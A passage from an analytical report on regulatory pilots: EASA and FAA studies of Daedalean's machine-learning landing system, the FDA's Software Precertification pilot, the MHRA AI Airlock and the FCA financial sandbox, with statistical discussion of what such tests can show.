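8. **Verify the data and learning independently.** Reviewers go back to the data to check that it matched the requirements and that the team used it correctly.
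9. **Verify the requirements.** Engineers test the complete system against what they set out to build.

The first and last of the nine steps are ordinary aviation practice, and the rest are new or heavily adapted. The team can return to an earlier step, for example to collect more images after a poor result, as long as it considers whether this makes its estimate of performance on unseen data unreliable. Daedalean did not complete the process. Its system was still under development, and the published error figures came from the validation set, which engineers use to choose between models.

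The process specifies what evidence to collect but not how good the results must be. In the persuasion model, this means it sets much of the test's design but not the threshold. This helps a regulator because a developer has less freedom to choose a convenient test. However, two agencies could adopt the same W-shaped process and accept very different products because each would set its own threshold.

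### How many images a guarantee needs

Learning assurance depends on inferring a network's performance on new images from its performance on a limited number of old ones. Statisticians can quantify this inference without knowing anything about how the network works.

Suppose that each image gets a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the network misplaces the runway by more than an agreed amount and 0 otherwise. Let Ê be the average loss on n held-out images and E the true average over all images from the same conditions. If the images are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

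P(|Ê − E| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 99.9% confidence that the gap is smaller than 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, so n must be at least ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 38,000 images. If a network misplaces the runway in 2% of those images, we can be 99.9% confident that its true failure rate is below 3%.

The landing system's camera takes six pictures a second, so it would collect 38,000 frames in an hour and three quarters. But successive frames are almost identical, so glare that confuses the network in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors on their training approaches stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. As a rough rule, every 18 frames then count as one independent image, so the 38,000 frames count as only about 2,100, and the guaranteed gap widens from 0.01 to about 0.04. Getting back to 0.01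 would take some 32 hours of video with a runway in view.

Even this is optimistic, because it accounts only for correlation between frames a few seconds apart, and all images of one runway share the same markings, trees and surroundings. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their error table because the network's errors there were noticeably biased, most likely for lack of training data. A good average over the other runways is of little help to a pilot landing on that one. For mistakes of this kind, the number of different runways matters more than the number of frames.

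Balduzzi and colleagues used a different bound, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and calculated it for a hypothetical test set of a million frames. They estimated that collecting that many frames would take 46 hours of flight and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. An aircraft manufacturer could easily do that. Greater precision quickly becomes impractical, however, because reducing the gap by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many images. A gap of 0.0001 would need 380 million independent images, which is two years of continuous video even if every frame counted as independent. Designers of large airliners aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours.

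For this reason, nobody proposes to rely on the network alone. The landing system also has a monitor that should reject unfamiliar images and a tracker that can bridge short gaps. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a network that misses the runway in 10% of frames and a tracker that loses it only after ten misses in a row. They estimate the chance of losing the runway during a five-minute track at about 1.6 in ten million. But they treat each miss as independent of the last, and a patch of glare can last longer than ten frames, which take less than two seconds. The real chance could be much higher, and finding out how much higher would require measuring how misses cluster.

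### Flight tests in Florida

The FAA funded its own study with Daedalean from September 2020 to September 2021. The agency wanted to know whether the landing system could help pilots of small private aircraft, including when satellite navigation fails, and whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of American certification rules.

The system uses one network to find the runway in the camera picture and a second to estimate six quantities from a small crop of that picture, such as the angle between the runway's edges. It then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude from these quantities. The system also looks up the runway's real width in a database, because a narrow runway close by can look the same as a wide one farther off. A filter then smooths the results from frame to frame.

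On 31 March 2021, a pilot from Avidyne, an avionics company that works with Daedalean, flew the system twice in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. Two FAA staff were invited on board to watch. Most of the approaches were at Sebastian, an airport Daedalean had used to train the network, and Vero Beach, which was not in the training data. The midday flight had clear weather. The evening flight began with the sun in the camera's view and ended after dark.

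Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches in their summary but describe twenty in their detailed account. The extra two are probably the final landings of each flight, back at Melbourne airport. Their appendix also plots twenty approaches, but it assigns eleven to the midday flight and nine to the evening one, while the main text reverses these numbers.

On the first approach, the system detected the runway 1.9 nautical miles away and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS measurements for most of the descent. It also worked on several approaches to the unfamiliar runways at Vero Beach. According to the main account, it engaged later as the light faded at Sebastian, but always more than one nautical mile from the runway. In the same account, the FAA's pilots said that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see.

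| What went wrong | Cause | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| It lost the runway during sharp manoeuvres | The prototype's slow computer searched for runways only every 1.4 seconds | Found the runway again after a few seconds |
| It could not settle on the intended runway at Vero Beach | A parallel runway came into view first | Gave no guidance |
| It misjudged height and distance | The database held the wrong runway width | Gave correct angles but wrong distances |
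| It followed something outside the runway | The monitor for unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off | Gave wrong guidance |
| It briefly took a river with two bridges for a runway | The bridges resembled the runway's two ends | Tracked the river while cruising between airports |

Wrong guidance is the most serious of these failures and the hardest to find in the report. The chapter on the flight tests describes approaches six and eight of the midday flight, when the system detected a problem and gave no guidance. The appendix describes approaches six and eight of the evening flight, when the system tracked something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. Given the confusion over numbering, these could be the same two approaches, in which case the accounts conflict on whether the pilot received false information. The executive summary mentions neither account and concludes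 that the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood".

Balduzzi and colleagues respond that the current version, with its monitor working, easily recognises such a situation. That may well be true, but the monitor was not running that day. The flights also could not have measured how often the system fails, because even twenty perfect approaches would have been compatible with a failure rate of almost 14% at 95% confidence. The flights all took place on one day in one part of Florida.

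The flights were more useful for finding causes, such as a slow computer and a wrong database entry. These have little to do with machine learning, and the FAA would not have found either by examining the network alone. An agency that learns this before writing its rules can ask for evidence about the database as well as the training images.

### Proof and public research

While a sample of images supports a claim about averages, formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, can support a claim about every input within a given range. For instance, they can prove that small changes in a network's input will never move its output by more than a fixed amount.

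EASA tested formal methods with Collins Aerospace, a large avionics manufacturer, in an innovation partnership called ForMuLA. The firm supplied a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a mistake is less urgent than it would be during a landing. The project's report, published in April 2023, showed that formal methods could help to check the network's stability, its robustness and some of its intended behaviour. But EASA acknowledges that the tools need further development before they can handle models with very many inputs. For example, a single colour tile from Daedalean's traffic system contains 786,432 numbers.

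ForMuLA partly answers the objection that EASA was learning from only one developer. It let the agency work with a second firm, Collins, and study a different kind of network and a different kind of evidence. It did not directly compare the two firms' methods, because Collins and Daedalean never tried them on the same problem.

Its results fed into MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched in May 2022 under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The partners were the Airbus-owned safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. MLEAP's final report came out in May 2024. In slides from the project, EASA notes that developers often fail to address whether their data are complete and representative, and that few tools exist for doing so. Four years after the landing study, this was still a serious gap in the W-shaped process, because every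 later guarantee relies on the data matching the conditions of use.

### From the studies to draft rules

The draft of EASA's first guidance on machine learning drew on both Daedalean studies and was 143 pages long. It covered only systems that assist a human, which EASA calls Level 1. Comments closed at the end of June 2021, and EASA published the final version in December. Avionics News (2023) said the guidance describes the W-shaped development process and "requires compliance with it". This overstates the guidance's force, since it was not law, but probably reflects how firms read it.

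Issue 2 of the guidance, published in March 2024, extended it to Level 2, where people and AI systems work together. Its worked examples include an aid that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. They also still include EASA's "Visual landing guidance system", whose heading includes Daedalean's name and contract.

EASA is developing binding rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, sets out its purpose, which is to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to allow the use of AI in specific parts of aviation. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and allowed three months for comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second would follow in 2026. EASA also published a proposed Issue 3 of the guidance, which adds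 reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous Level 3 systems. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented both documents, still under their draft titles, to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. More than seven years after the landing study began, the work has produced detailed guidance and draft rules.

Learning assurance, the W-shaped process and the landing example can all be traced from the joint studies to EASA's guidance. The studies are less closely linked to NPA 2025-07, whose requirements Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes as independent of any particular technology and concerned with matters such as transparency and human oversight. Those themes come at least as much from the AI Act as from the joint work on runway images.

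Even if an idea passed from a study into EASA's guidance, EASA might have written the same thing without Daedalean, because other groups were working on the same problem. A committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, with more than 500 members, published its concerns about existing standards in April 2021. A month earlier, a French and Canadian project whose members included Airbus and Thales had issued a white paper on certifying machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked for Daedalean, judge the findings of both to be compatible with the company's own. Perhaps any competent group would have arrived at something like the W, though both documents came out a year after the landing study and may have borrowed from it. Daedalean itself says only that its reports "partly led to" the guidance.

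Theory predicts that rules will suit the design of the developer that took part, and there is some sign of this. Both studies and the 2021 guidance concentrated on networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in flight, which is how Daedalean's products work. A firm using reinforcement learning had to wait until 2026 for a draft that covered its method. But the record also fits an innocent explanation, which is that fixed networks are the easiest to analyse and the nearest to the market, so a sensible regulator would have begun with them anyway.

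### What outsiders could check

The terms of the EASA studies were restrictive for outsiders. Daedalean held the copyright, an appendix was delayed, and two sections of the traffic study are still missing from the public version. One is the fault tree, which shows how a mistake by the network could combine with other failures to cause an accident. The other specifies how rigorously each component must be developed. A rival can therefore read the general method but cannot see how EASA and Daedalean applied it where it matters most for safety.

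The FAA's report is more open in this respect. It includes fault trees for two failures of the landing system and a table of assurance levels. However, all sixteen listed authors are from Daedalean, and a notice at the front states that their conclusions are not FAA policy. Apart from a few remarks by FAA pilots, the report does not include the agency's own assessment of the results. The traffic study lists six authors from EASA and seven from Daedalean, with one principal author from each side. An outsider would want both the FAA's level of disclosure and EASA's shared responsibility for the text.

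The FAA paid for its study, while EASA charged Daedalean for its time. This may help explain why the FAA's report reveals more about the product, but two studies are too few to be sure.

A more troubling weakness is that EASA drafted its guidance alongside the traffic study without first publishing what it intended to require. The closest it came was its AI roadmap, which it published in February 2020, seven months into the landing study. No public document shows what EASA thought before it met Daedalean's engineers, so nobody can tell whether its standards changed or in which direction.

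There were also real protections. The disclaimers left EASA free to refuse Daedalean's products. The public could read 104 of the landing study's 135 pages and 113 of the traffic study's 136, which is enough for a competent engineer to criticise the method. Cima and colleagues report that others have since tried the W-shaped process successfully on different aviation systems. The consultations also gave Daedalean's competitors, who had the expertise and the motive, a chance to object to anything that favoured it. Passengers had the same right to comment, but few of them could have judged a bound on a neural network's error.

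None of this suggests that EASA was lenient with Daedalean. The evidence is weaker on whether the two came to overlook the same problems, because no independent party has publicly repeated the tests.

### PilotEye and the sale of Daedalean

Daedalean worked with Avidyne to develop the traffic-detection system into a commercial product called PilotEye. Certification would be the first real test of whether learning assurance can satisfy a regulator that has to decide whether to approve a product. There appears to be no public announcement that either EASA or the FAA has certified PilotEye. Until one of them does, the technology has not reached level eight of EASA's readiness scale, and there is no service record for judging whether the W-shaped process makes aircraft safer.

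In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million in cash and shares. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus had paused its plans for a hydrogen-powered hypersonic aircraft and would concentrate on advanced uncrewed aircraft. After completing the purchase, Destinus (2026) promised that Daedalean's team would continue to support civil aviation, but it also emphasised defence in the announcement.

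EASA is a civil regulator and does not certify military aircraft, so the methods Daedalean refined with it could enter service first in machines outside its authority. A subsidiary of a defence company now also owns the rights to the joint reports. EASA keeps the published method and whatever its engineers learned, but it cannot make Destinus finish the civil product.

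## Pilots of new oversight methods for medical devices

From July 2017 to September 2022, the FDA ran an oversight pilot to find out whether it could review medical software faster by also judging the company that wrote it. The agency was studying its own procedure, whereas EASA and Daedalean studied a product. The British medicines regulator began a different kind of trial, for medical AI, in 2024.

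### Judging the company as well as the product

Since 1976, American law has sorted medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually argues, in a submission called a 510(k), that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new type of device and sets "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet.

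This system suits hardware better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. Many submissions also repeat information about how a company works in general, such as how it tests code and tracks defects. The FDA's idea, called Software Precertification or Pre-Cert, was to check this once for each company and then ask for less with each product. It had four components:

1. **Excellence Appraisal.** The FDA judges the company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture".
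2. **Review Determination.** The FDA and the company work out whether a product needs review before sale and, if so, what kind.
3. **Streamlined Review.** The FDA examines only what is specific to the product, such as its clinical evidence.
4. **Real-World Performance.** The company monitors the product in use and shares the results.

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) sets out a plan for testing the hypothesis that a company appraisal and a streamlined product review together give the agency as good a basis as traditional review for deciding that a product is reasonably safe and effective. The hypothesis assumes that good development processes reliably lead to good products, but a careful company can still build well-made software on a mistaken clinical idea.

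In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies for its software precertification pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because of a law on government paperwork. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report, explains that an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or organisations the same questions. The FDA could have applied for that approval. In 2019 it let companies outside the nine volunteer products as test cases.

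### The 2019 test plan

The plan had retrospective and prospective parts. For the retrospective tests, staff would take an application the agency had already reviewed and extract only the material a streamlined review would include. Reviewers would read this material, list what other information they needed, and check whether an appraisal of the company would have provided it.

The prospective tests would use new products. A company would go through an appraisal and then file a complete, ordinary application. Staff would assemble a mock short package, and a separate team would try to reach a decision without seeing the rest of the application. If it could not, it could ask to see specific parts. The FDA would then base its official decision on the full application.

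This was a sensible design. Both reviews covered the same product, so differences between companies could not distort the comparison. Patients ran no extra risk, since the mock review had no effect on regulatory decisions. The FDA also published its method before most of the testing, which EASA did not do with its expectations for neural networks. However, the plan measured the new review against the old one, so if both missed the same dangerous flaw, that would count as a success.

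The standard of proof was weaker than the design. The FDA would revise the model after each test and consider it confirmed once it "remains static over multiple premarket submissions". A model can stop changing because it works or because the test cases are too similar. The FDA did not say how many disagreements between the two reviews would count as failure. It also presumed the result before the experiment, writing that by the end it "will have demonstrated" that the new process satisfied the legal requirements.

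### What the tests found

The FDA finished the retrospective tests by May 2019 and reported that experienced reviewers could generally reach a decision from the short package and an appraisal summary (FDA, 2019). But staff had based that summary on visits to the pilot companies and public comments, so it did not necessarily describe the company that made the product. The FDA also did not report how many applications the reviewers read, or how often they reached the same decision as the original review.

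The final report gives a less favorable account of the same tests. A bare statement that a company was precertified could work if reviewers accepted it, and so could a detailed report that they examined in full. Reports in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. Neither workable option is very attractive, because the bare statement requires reviewers to take the company's quality on trust, and Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that the detailed report could be as much work as the documents it replaces.

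A more basic problem in the prospective reviews was that the withheld information reviewers needed to match an ordinary review varied from case to case, according to the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020). If an appraisal covered everything general about a company, the FDA could leave the same information out of every application, but it evidently could not yet do so.

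The agency planned to get more test cases from applications it had already authorised. These tests can show whether a short review approves good products, but not whether it rejects bad ones, because a reviewer who approved everything would agree with the original decision every time.

It is unclear how many companies and products went through the process, because the final report's account of the testing mentions only "several" in-person appraisals and "few devices". In the in-person appraisals, a team with at least five kinds of expert, including a clinician and a software specialist, spent three or four days with each company, less than the five days the FDA had expected. The pandemic then pushed the agency towards remote appraisals, which went into less depth but were still useful.

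The early appraisals had no fixed criteria because the FDA did not want to constrain the design too soon. That is reasonable when exploring an idea, but it made the results too vague to support regulatory decisions, so they could not be used to test the hypothesis either.

The pilot's most concrete product was a collection of 250 performance indicators and metrics. The FDA gathered them from the appraisals, site visits, a public workshop, written comments and published literature, and sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws a faulty update. The collection is a useful catalogue of what software companies measure, but the FDA did not show that companies with better scores make safer devices. In 2020 it admitted that measures of health benefit were harder to find than measures of usability or of how fast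 companies dealt with safety risks.

The final report is clear that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA needed more work before it could say which ones might go on sale after an appraisal alone. These findings count against the boldest version of Pre-Cert. The more modest hypothesis, that an appraisal plus a streamlined review is as good as an ordinary review, remained largely untested.

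### Why the FDA wanted a new law

The FDA concluded that it could not practically run Pre-Cert under existing law. The main difficulty was the De Novo route, which the agency had chosen as the pilot's legal basis. If it had authorised an app from one of the nine companies and made parts of the appraisal a special control, a competitor outside the pilot with an equivalent app would have had to meet the same condition. The FDA could therefore try the method on only a few devices and could not confine the legal effects to them.

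The FDA also had no power to make the companies hand over more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to turn it into a method that gave consistent results. The plan's most radical idea, letting precertified companies put some lower-risk products straight on the market, would have needed legislation from the start.

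A new law would have solved only some of these problems. Congress could give the FDA power to demand data in a standard format, but it could not remove the variation in what reviewers needed to know. Lenz also noted that the report gives no details of the powers the agency wanted. After five years of work, the agency could tell Congress that the old framework was a poor fit, but not what should replace it.

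### The critics and the replies

Some of these problems had been visible for years. In October 2018, after the FDA cleared an electrocardiogram sensor for Apple's smartwatch, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to ask the agency whether the pilot complied with existing requirements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate Democrats question if FDA’s digital health pre-certification will ‘compromise public safety’*. The FDA replied the following June, calling the effort critical for smart oversight of a fast-changing field, MedTech Dive reported.

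The senators were not satisfied and sent 18 more questions in October 2019. Mezher (2019) reports in *Senators Reiterate Concerns About FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* that one of their main concerns was that companies would have some freedom to choose the indicators on which the FDA judged them. They also questioned whether Congress had ever meant the De Novo route to support a pilot that changed how the agency reviews devices. Finally, they were concerned that the FDA planned to rely on companies' own analyses of how their products performed in use, without collecting the raw data.

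The final report largely supports the senators' view of De Novo, though it treats the route as impractical rather than unlawful. The pilot did not settle the arguably more important question about raw data. In the persuasion model, a company that chooses the indicators and then analyses the data has even more control than one that only designs the test.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for medical device companies, had also warned the FDA early on that it lacked the legal authority. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was unworkable. He also blamed the industry for encouraging the FDA. His criticism is more persuasive because it partly runs against his clients' interests. Most of them are long-established companies that, unlike start-ups, could supply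 the years of data that an appraisal rewards. He also worried that the FDA would try to remedy its lack of authority by asking Congress for almost unlimited discretion.

The agency and the participants defended the pilot as a way to learn. At a conference in 2022, Brendan O'Leary, who then led the FDA's digital health centre, said that some companies had prepared themselves for an inspection but found that the process was a discussion. Damien McPhillips of Boston Scientific said his teams had felt "very empowered" by the chance to show their work. Szymon Perkowski of the data company BetterOmics liked that usability, engineering and complaints staff all answered questions, which a single quality manager would normally have done. RAPS's *MedCon* (2022) records these remarks and notes that McPhillips and Perkowski also praised the prospect of faster releases.

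O'Leary and Perkowski are probably right that an agency that talks to the engineers who fix faults will learn things that a written submission leaves out. But the companies' satisfaction is not evidence that the method protects patients. A badly run company might also enjoy a friendly discussion, and the pilot gives little idea of whether the FDA's staff would have noticed that the company was badly run.

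### Did the pilot lead to change control plans?

Pre-Cert's defenders could also credit it with the predetermined change control plans that came afterwards. Such a plan describes, before a device goes on sale, which changes its maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once a regulator has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This is particularly useful for AI devices, whose makers may want to retrain them on new data. The plans address the same problem as Pre-Cert, but that alone doesn't show that they grew out of it.

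The dates make this doubtful. The FDA set out its approach to change protocols in a 2019 white paper, when the pilot's comparisons had hardly begun. Thompson told Al-Faruque that by October 2022 the agency had approved products on that basis several times, and he thought much of the model could work under existing law. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over change control plans but did not enact precertification.

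The two ideas also differ in that Pre-Cert would have had the regulator rely on a company's general competence across many products, while a change control plan has it rely on a test of a specific change. Both require monitoring a product after it goes on sale, and staff who worked on one may well have influenced the other. Beyond that, there is little reason to think the FDA needed the pilot to develop change control plans. The main chapters of the pilot's final report do not mention them among the findings.

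### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, opened its AI Airlock in spring 2024. Pre-Cert was a test of whether a new method worked, whereas the MHRA used real products to find out where the existing rules fail. It calls the programme a sandbox, but the AI systems in its tests did not influence anyone's treatment, so the programme is closer to an oversight pilot than to the sandboxes in which financial firms serve customers.

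The first round of the MHRA's AI Airlock pilot had 40 applicants. The MHRA took five, and four finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency chose seven of 51 applications for the second round. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) shows that 76% of the 51 applications came from very small or small enterprises. Joining the pilot was free, but companies had to pay for their own studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* page.

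The MHRA and each company together wrote a test plan with up to three settings: simulation, virtual testing and real-world testing. A simulation is a workshop in which regulators, clinicians, engineers and patients discuss invented scenarios. In virtual testing, the company runs its system on a computer with controlled data. Real-world testing puts the system where staff would use it, but its output is not used in decisions about patients. In the second round, though, the MHRA used the term "real-world testing" for tests on past or synthetic data. Four of the seven products in that round had only the simulation workshops.

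| Product | Regulatory question | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| **First round, 2024–25** | | |
| Philips AutoImpression | Can artificial radiology reports serve as evidence? | Using one AI model to grade another's 4,000 reports risked reinforcing shared errors |
| AutoMedica SmartGuideline | How should makers control invented answers? | No invented answers to 436 questions, against 23 from a baseline model |
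| OncoFlow | How much should a system explain, and to whom? | Several methods looked promising, but companies wanted clearer expectations |
| Newton's Tree FAMOS | Can hospitals monitor AI as they use it? | Monitoring of 180 reports found over-reliance on AI at one of two hospital sites |
| **Second round, 2025–26** | | |
| TORTUS | When does a note-taking tool start giving clinical advice? | Possible out-of-scope content in 39% of notes without safeguards and 20% with them |
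| Numan's Nu and Aegis | When does a weight-loss assistant become a medical device? | Harmless features could add up to a medical function |
| NHS Safe Summarisation | Which updates can a plan approve in advance? | A working set of triggers and checks that can block an update |
| Eye2Gene | How can makers monitor AI for rare diseases? | Too few confirmed diagnoses to set reliable warning levels |
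| DeepX AI | How can makers find and correct bias by skin tone? | No settled answer on using foreign or synthetic data |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | When does an improved version need a new assessment? | Better performance with the same purpose and risk class, and no clear rule to apply |
| Octopath | What if AI sees more than the pathologist? | The system detected 32% more dividing cells, so human judgement was a doubtful yardstick |

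The SmartGuideline experiment is the easiest to interpret. The system looks up passages in national clinical guidelines and bases its answers on them. The baseline model invented something in about 5% of its answers, while SmartGuideline made no errors in 436 answers. This is a real improvement, but even if the questions were a fair sample of what doctors ask, the true error rate could still be almost 0.7%, or one answer in 146. The MHRA sensibly concluded that it should encourage this kind of safeguard while also watching for rare errors after launch.

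In the FAMOS project, monitoring found that doctors relied too heavily on an AI system, a risk that comes from the users as much as from the system itself. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and the doctor's level of experience contributed to this over-reliance. Testing the software alone would not have revealed it. The project had only two sites, too few to show how common the problem is.

The company TORTUS tested one safeguard that removes invented content and another that stops users from manipulating the system into going beyond its purpose. Both worked in virtual testing. In realistic use, the first still worked, but the second had no significant effect because users were not trying to manipulate the system. The MHRA's advisers took this as a warning that makers may prepare for dramatic attacks that rarely happen and neglect the ordinary variety of clinical work.

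In the same report, the MHRA says that out-of-scope content fell from about 39% of real-world notes to 20% with safeguards active. The safeguard against invented content may account for the fall, but the report does not explain how the two findings fit together. Even 20% is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its stated purpose.

TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989, and workshop participants expected doctors to check such a reliable tool less and less carefully. Human review is often the main safeguard in a maker's risk assessment, so the MHRA now recommends that makers monitor whether the review still works. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automatic transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee that rate themselves.

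The workshops also showed that people judge a borderline product differently depending on how it is presented. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed the intended purpose in general terms, but cared much more about what the product did when they saw a concrete scenario. A regulator that relied on written descriptions could easily make the wrong decision. This is a useful finding about the MHRA's own methods, though it comes from a discussion rather than a controlled experiment.

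The MHRA acknowledged in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the pilot tests were a snapshot of the companies' wider validation work. The second-round case studies are the companies' own accounts, which the agency analysed alongside the workshops. This gives each company considerable influence over the evidence, but the company has less to gain from that influence because the results do not count towards approval.

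### From findings to rules

The second report makes 31 recommendations to the MHRA, manufacturers and the approved bodies that assess devices in Britain. None of this is formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. Neither the page nor the report identifies a rule or guidance document that the agency has changed because of the Airlock.

Change control plans are the closest match between the joint work and later rules. On 8 May 2026, the MHRA published draft regulations that would introduce these plans in Britain (MHRA, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that an approved body would have to accept a plan before the manufacturer could use it. The Airlock report recommended statutory provisions of this kind in June, a month after the draft came out. Officials may have drawn on the February workshops, but the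 MHRA had already published principles for such plans, and regulators in several countries were working on them. As with EASA's guidance, the joint work is consistent with the rules, but it is not clear that it led to them.

The draft covers only products that need assessment by an approved body, which leaves out general diagnostic products such as PANProfiler. Yet PANProfiler's maker, Panakeia, concluded in the Airlock that a change control plan would be a promising way to handle updates like its own.

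The Airlock's findings also went to a national commission that the MHRA had set up to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Because the commission also heard from patients, clinicians and industry, it is hard to tell which recommendations drew on the Airlock's findings.

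On the same day, the MHRA opened a third phase, which has three years of funding and focuses on monitoring devices after they go on sale. Academics can now apply as well as manufacturers. A separate Airlock for AI in mental health followed on 23 November. The third phase's longer funding responds to a complaint that testing in the second round was too short. The MHRA invited applications for that round in June 2025, but testing did not start until December or January and lasted about five months. Technical experts thought six to twelve months would be better.

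Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second round for the MHRA, found that participants were highly satisfied with the workshops and the chance to speak openly. Some found the sessions too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. Participants most consistently asked for clearer guidance and policy changes. Woodnewton could not yet determine whether the programme had improved the MHRA's regulation of AI.

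### What a pilot can test

A regulator finds obstacles like the FDA's problem with De Novo by trying to use a new procedure. Technical research, such as EASA and Daedalean's work on runway images, might never reveal them. The regulator can also learn whether two reviewers need the same information, whether companies can supply usable data, and how much staff time the work takes. These practical questions matter because even a well-engineered safety case is of little use to an agency that cannot process it.

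A regulator can find practical problems in a new procedure by piloting it with a handful of companies. The FDA learned this way that its appraisals were too vague. Measuring whether the new procedure is as safe as the old one requires a much larger sample. If a streamlined review doubled the share of products later found to have a serious fault from 5% to 10%, the FDA would need about 435 products under each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Its pilot had nine companies, few devices, and no control group whose products it could follow after launch.

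The choice of companies matters as much as the number. Pre-Cert would have depended on telling well-run companies from badly run ones, but the badly run ones probably didn't volunteer, a selection effect that also complicates studies of financial sandboxes. If every volunteer is well run, an appraisal that passes them all will appear accurate even if it can't detect a badly run company.

The FDA could have reduced this problem without any new law by including applications it had refused, or products that their makers later recalled, in the retrospective tests. If reviewers had caught the faulty ones using only the short package, that would have been better evidence for Pre-Cert than more approvals. A second team could also have appraised the same company without seeing the first team's conclusions, to show whether the verdict depended on who carried out the visit. Both checks would have been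 possible with nine companies.

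## Statistical studies of sandboxes and joint projects in finance

The FDA's pilot had too few companies for a statistical test. Britain's financial sandbox has accepted about 200 applications since 2016, and two groups of economists have compared the firms in its early cohorts with similar firms outside it. These comparisons matter beyond British finance because about 50 countries had copied the sandbox by 2020 and the EU's AI Act extends the idea to AI systems.

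### From application to exit

The FCA at first took firms in cohorts, but since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time. The FCA describes the process in its guide for applicants.

1. **Application.** The firm submits a test plan. It must show that its product is new, that consumers would benefit and that it needs the regulator's help.
2. **Assessment.** Staff sift applications within two or three weeks. A panel of senior officials decides on the rest in another eight to twelve, and a firm that it turns down cannot appeal.
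3. **Preparation.** A case officer spends about four weeks with the firm on the details of the test. A firm that needs a licence applies for restricted authorisation, which lets it do only what the test requires.
4. **Testing.** The firm sells the product to a limited number of real customers for about six months. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it must have safeguards in place and be able to compensate anyone it harms.
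5. **Exit.** The firm sends the FCA a final report within three months and can apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted.

A reply to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, gives the number of applications and acceptances.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016–2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohorts 6 and 7 (2020–2021) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
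| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

These rows total 823 applications and 202 acceptances, excluding the first three months of 2024. Some recent applicants may still be waiting for a decision. Of the 55 applications the FCA accepted in the first two cohorts, only 41 reached testing.

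Both statistical studies cover the first five cohorts, when the FCA accepted about one application in three. In the latest year it accepted one in ten. According to its *Theme 4* page, the FCA most often refused firms because they did not need the support or were not offering a genuine innovation. Today's participants have therefore passed a stricter selection than the firms in the studies, so the results may not apply to them.

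### What happened to firms that entered

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) asked whether entering the sandbox helped young financial technology firms raise money, one of the programme's stated aims. They used data from PitchBook, a commercial database of investments, from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. They found 106 of the 118 participants on the FCA's list in the database. Removing large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, and firms with incomplete records, left 56. For each firm, they recorded the capital raised in every quarter, entering zero if there was no deal.

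Their basic regression, in plain notation, is

y(f,t) = β · Post(f,t) + γ · X(f) · Post(f,t) + θ(f) + τ(t) + ε(f,t).

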